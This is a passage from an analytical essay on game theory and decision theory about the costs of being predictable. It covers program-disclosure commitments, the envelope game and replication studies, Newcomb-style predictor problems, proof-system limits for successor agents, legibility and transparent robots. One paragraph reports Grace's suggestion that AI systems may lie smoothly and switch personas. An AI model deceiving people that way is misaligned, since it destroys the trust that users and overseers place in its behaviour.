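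The result depends on demanding assumptions. Players can withhold information but can't fake it, and they start with the same beliefs about how likely each kind of player is. They all see a random signal that none of them controls. They can make their actions and disclosures depend on the other players' commitments, and everybody can verify that these commitments will hold. DiGiovanni and Clifton say neither human institutions nor the AI systems that existed when they wrote could do all this.

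The programs don't have to be exact copies of each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt Oesterheld's simulating program and let all the programs share their random draws so that simulations stop together even with many players. A player can still gain a little by submitting a different program, but if ε is 1 percent, the gain is at most about 2 percent of the largest payoff in the game.

The code may also contain the secret itself. If B's program includes the location of its weak point, A learns that location by reading the program, before B has decided to disclose anything. B could keep its secrets in a separate module and show A only the part that makes decisions. Or both sides could put copies of their programs in a sealed computer, where the copies read each other in full and report only the agreed actions and disclosures. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the computer would erase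 its contents. Each side would have to trust the sealed computer, but would no longer have to choose between showing the other side everything and showing it nothing.

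## What it costs to make yourself easy to predict

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, each country can show the other the part of its program that makes decisions and hide the rest. Most agents can't separate these parts so cleanly, and they become easier to predict only by changing how they decide. This can mean staying ignorant of what they could gain by cheating, refusing to make exceptions, or reasoning less well than they could.

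### The unopened envelope

Suppose a clerk keeps a company's secrets, and every month a rival firm sends her a sealed envelope stating what it would pay for them. She can open the envelope before deciding whether to sell, or decide without opening it. The company learns whether she opened it and whether she sold, then keeps or dismisses her. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) analyses a game of this form, called the *envelope game*.

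We can give the clerk a payoff of 1 for each month she stays loyal. If she sells, she gets the bribe instead, which is 2 nine times out of ten and 30 the rest of the time. The company gains 1 from a loyal month and loses 20 if she sells. If it keeps her on, there is a 90 percent chance that the job lasts another month. With *a* for her monthly payoff and *w* for the chance of another month, a clerk who is always loyal expects

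*a*/(1 − *w*) = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10

Suppose first that the company dismisses any clerk who opens an envelope. Once she opens one, she will lose her job anyway, so she might as well sell, whatever the offer. Opening an envelope therefore gets her a single bribe, worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.8 on average. This is less than 10, so she leaves the envelopes sealed and stays loyal.

If the company instead lets her look and dismisses her only for selling, she will eventually find an offer of 30 and take it. For loyalty to be stable, the job must be worth at least the *highest* bribe if she looks, but only the *average* bribe if she doesn't.

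| Chance the job lasts another month | Value of staying loyal | Loyal without looking? | Loyal after looking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.3 | No | No |
| 90% | 10 | Yes | No |
| 98% | 50 | Yes | Yes |

In the middle row, a company that lets the clerk look inside the envelopes loses 5.8 on average before she sells and has to be dismissed. The company would do better to dismiss her after the first month whatever she did, but a clerk who expects this sells at once. She then gets 4.8 and the company loses 20. If she leaves the envelopes sealed, each of them gets 10.

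By doing this, the clerk always forgoes the 30. If she could secretly read the offers and sell only for the large one, she would average 20.5, about twice what she earns by honestly not looking. Hoffman and colleagues therefore have to assume that nobody can look while appearing not to. They argue that people often give themselves away by asking questions or taking longer to decide. Their assumption is narrower than the one behind Gauthier's constrained maximisation, because observers need to detect only whether somebody has looked, but it fails in the same way if people can fake not looking.

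The company has no reason to forbid the clerk from looking unless betrayal does enough harm. If a leak cost it 5 instead of 20, it would still gain 0.4 a month on average from a clerk who sold only for 30, so it would keep her on and let her look.

Hoffman and colleagues give a reason for the company to dismiss a clerk who looked and then stayed loyal, even though it has lost nothing. If there is even a small chance of the clerk looking, they argue, the company does better to take looking into account, because a clerk who looks this month may find the large bribe next month. They also simulated populations in which successful strategies spread, and cooperation without looking emerged without anybody calculating its advantages. People may simply feel that it is wrong to look. We tend to warm to a colleague who agrees to proofread a paper without asking how long it is, and to worry about a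 fiancé who brings up a prenuptial agreement. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) makes a similar argument for people who deal with each other only once.

The clerk is the one harmed by her own ignorance, but a refusal to look sometimes harms other people. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that people who treat some trade-offs as unthinkable earn trust by doing so, while the bans they support, such as the ban on euthanasia, harm society. The researchers haven't shown that such taboos meet their model's conditions, which require the temptation to be large but rare.

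### Experiments on not looking

*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) tested the idea in two experiments. In one, participants chose whether to find out exactly what cooperating would cost them, and in the other, the experimenters measured how long participants considered the cost. Participants were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could see how they decided. Observers considered these people more trustworthy than those who calculated before cooperating, and the uncalculating cooperators were in fact more trustworthy.

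Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate one central result from Jordan's paper with 1,826 participants, compared with 735 in the original, and found no significant effect. Their study, *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, re-ran 26 online experiments, testing one result from each paper. They caution that a failure to replicate one result doesn't necessarily extend to a paper's other results.

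In *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, Engeler and Raihani (2024) ran a version with 1,306 pairs of people. The first player had 10 pence and could pay to help someone a cheat had left with nothing. Helping cost between 0 and 10 pence, and the player could check the exact price before deciding. The second player then chose how much of another 10 pence to send to the first. The experimenters tripled this sum, and the first player decided what share to return.

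When the second player could see whether the first had checked, 69 percent of first players checked, compared with 78 percent when checking was hidden. The table compares the players who helped:

| | Helped without checking | Checked, then helped |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 10 pence that observers sent | 63.4% | 60.6% |
| Share of the money that helpers returned | 48.7% | 43.5% |

Helpers who hadn't checked were more generous afterwards. The evidence that observers trusted them more is weaker. The difference was not statistically significant across all participants, but it was among those who had understood the instructions well. A separate Bayesian test also supported a difference.

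The reward for not checking was less than half a penny in any case. The extra 2.8 percent of 10 pence became 0.85 pence after tripling, and the helper returned about 49 percent of that. This is poor compensation for agreeing to pay an unknown price of up to 10 pence, though the extra trust could be worth much more in a long relationship like the clerk's.

People who paid to punish the cheat instead of helping the victim also checked the price less often when observed, but observers didn't trust them more for it. People can punish out of spite as well as a sense of fairness, so someone who punishes regardless of the price may not seem a safer partner.

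### Giving up exceptions and abilities

People can avoid responding to a temptation by following a rigid rule, as well as by refusing to look. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* presents a model in which people decide whether to contribute to a joint project before others decide whether to trust them. Some have a good excuse for not contributing, but observers can't be sure it is genuine. A contribution earns trust because it shows that the contributor is willing to make a sacrifice, and the project's benefit doesn't affect whether people keep contributing. Observers may therefore demand a sacrifice that helps nobody as a display of loyalty, even from people with legitimate excuses.

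An agent can also become more predictable by lacking certain abilities. Grace (2026), in *When will AI surpass us at being limited?*, observes that people trust each other partly because they can't fully control their faces and find it hard to behave in a completely new way. A friend who has been kind for five years will probably stay kind. We couldn't assume this of someone able to keep up a kind persona for five years and then switch to another. She suggests that AI systems may already be better than people at lying smoothly and changing personas, which could make them less attractive partners. Likewise, an employer might prefer an accountant who doesn't know how to hack into the accounts.

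Being unable to do something is more convincing than promising not to do it, but an agent that lacks an ability also lacks it where it would be useful. A clerk who chooses to leave a rival's envelopes sealed can still open all her other post. A traveller who can't control his facial expressions gets a lift through the desert because the driver can read his face, but he later loses at poker in town because the other players can read it too.

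### Out-calculating a generous predictor

In a game like matching pennies, a player who can out-calculate a predictor can defy every prediction. The computer scientist Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem, now known as *agent simulates predictor*, in which the same ability leaves an agent with less money.

The predictor in this version can't simulate the agent in detail, so it relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power. But the agent can simulate the predictor, so before choosing it works out whether the closed box contains $1,000,000. Either way, taking both boxes gets it another $1,000, so it takes both. The predictor can foresee this without a detailed simulation, so it leaves the closed box empty and the agent gets $1,000.

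An agent too weak to calculate the prediction could still reason, as functional decision theorists do, that the prediction depends on how it decides. It would then take only the closed box and find the million in it. The stronger agent's extra computing power has therefore cost it $999,000. Being updateless doesn't help the stronger agent, because it learns the prediction from a calculation instead of an observation, and then treats it as fixed.

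Vladimir Slepnev posed a formal version of the problem in 2011. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* discusses a possible defence of taking both boxes. In these models, the agent can't prove that the predictor's proof system is free of contradictions, so it has no guarantee that the predictor reasons correctly. But the agent can prove that taking one box would get it nothing, and can't prove that it would get a million, which seems backwards for an agent facing a good predictor.

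Working out the prediction does no harm by itself. An agent that did so and then ignored the result would get the million, provided the predictor could tell that the agent would ignore it. Like Gauthier's constrained maximiser, the agent would have to be able to pass up an available gain.

### Reasoning that others can check

One proposed solution is for each agent to use only reasoning that the other can rely on. Suppose two agents reach their conclusions by proof, and the first has the stronger proof system. The first can prove that the second's system is *sound*, meaning that everything it proves is true, but the second can't prove this about the first's. If the first wants the second to rely on its conclusions, it can restrict itself to a third system, weak enough for the second to prove sound.

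The first agent then loses every conclusion that needs the stronger system, which can be serious. For example, if PrudentBot restricted itself to FairBot's proof system, it could no longer prove that FairBot punishes defectors, so the two programs would defect against each other instead of cooperating.

The second agent also has to know that the first used the weak system before it can rely on the first's conclusion, because a conclusion looks the same whichever system produced it. The first agent could show this by restricting itself to that system early, after so little calculation that the second can simulate the whole decision.

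In Drescher's problem, both sides would have to limit themselves. A predictor that wants the agent to take one box first commits to a weak logical system that the agent knows is sound, then simulates the agent. The system can be weak because the predictor only has to assume that a program run twice will do the same thing both times. The agent uses no more computing power than the predictor can simulate. It follows the predictor's calculation up to the commitment and stops there, knowing that the prediction will match whatever it chooses. It then takes only the closed box and gets $1,000,000.

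This works only if the agent knows it faces such a predictor. An agent that reasoned less in the hope of meeting one could easily lose more in its other dealings than it gained. The agent must also trust the weak system. If it thinks the predictor's reasoning is too unlikely to be sound, it will take both boxes as before.

An agent that designs its own successors, and wants to prove that each will reason soundly, has to accept such a restriction repeatedly. Its proof systems can be ranked in levels, where level 0 is ordinary arithmetic and each higher level adds the assumption that all the levels below it are sound. An agent at level 10 can vouch for a successor at level 9, which can vouch for one at level 8. After ten successors the line reaches level 0, where the agent can't vouch for any successor by this method. Using certain infinite levels instead allows extremely long lines of successors,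 but every line still ends.

The agent can at least avoid repeating its work. It marks each note to its later selves with the level at which it checked the contents, and a later self trusts any note from a level below its own. Results in ordinary mathematics, checked at level 0, stay usable until the last step. But the agent can't pass on a proof of its later self's soundness in a form that the later self could accept.

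### Moves that a player can explain

An agent can try to make itself predictable by explaining its reasons, but it may not be able to put its best reasons into words. In *Limits to Legibility*, Jan Kulveit imagines asking a Go grandmaster to justify his moves and to play only the moves he can justify best. Kulveit expects the grandmaster to play much worse, because much of his skill lies in a trained sense of which positions are promising.

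The Go program AlphaGo has the same division. It searches through possible sequences of moves, which anyone can follow on a board, and uses a neural network to evaluate positions. The network's judgement reflects a huge number of games, and nobody can easily trace it to particular ones. If AlphaGo spent much more of its computing power on search and less on the network, its moves would be easier to explain but worse.

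Pressure to explain can also make an agent *harder* to predict. Kulveit thinks people often reach a conclusion by intuition and then find an argument for it. If somebody refutes the argument, they may keep the conclusion anyway, so an observer who took the argument seriously would predict them wrongly. Or they may abandon the conclusion too, even though the intuition behind it was sound.

Kulveit accepts that society would probably benefit from somewhat more transparent reasoning. But he thinks people should be free to rely on an intuition they can't explain, as long as they describe where it comes from and how well it has worked. For example, someone might say that he has met a hundred people in similar situations and that his feelings about them were right more than half the time.

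The grandmaster is a thought experiment, and Kulveit doesn't measure how much strength the grandmaster would lose, though it could plausibly be a good deal. But many observers don't need an explanation. The driver in the desert only needs to know whether the hitchhiker will pay. Where a track record or an honest face is enough to predict the choice, the agent can keep its best methods without explaining them.

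### Robots that don't show what they can do

Signalling takes effort even when nobody has anything to hide. *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey, 2023) studies a person and a robot arm that share the goal of building the tallest tower of blocks that won't fall over. The robot is either capable, and can reach any block, or confused, and can reach only the nearer, smaller ones. The person doesn't know which, but should add larger blocks if the robot is capable and smaller ones if it is confused.

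One might expect a capable robot to show what it can do straight away. But exaggerated movements slow the work down, and the person may need to see several before understanding them. Suppose signalling costs the team 2 points a round until the person understands, which takes *m* rounds, and better coordination then gains 1 point a round. Over *T* rounds, signalling pays if

(*T* − *m*) − 2*m* > 0, that is, if *T* > 3*m*

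The job has to last more than six rounds if a person catches on in two, and more than fifteen if they need five.

Sagheb and colleagues prove that it is sometimes best for both kinds of robot to behave identically and build the smaller tower, so that the person never learns which kind they are working with. Their analysis and simulations suggest that this is more likely when the job is short or the person learns slowly. They then tested robots with 43 participants, some online and some in person. In short interactions, participants scored higher with opaque robots than with transparent ones and rated the two about equally.

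The study is small and compares only two kinds of robot at a time. The person would build a better tower if he knew from the start what the robot could reach, so the study doesn't show that ignorance helps him. The team loses points only because the robot has to move its arm to show him its reach, and a label on its base might give him the same information without losing any points.
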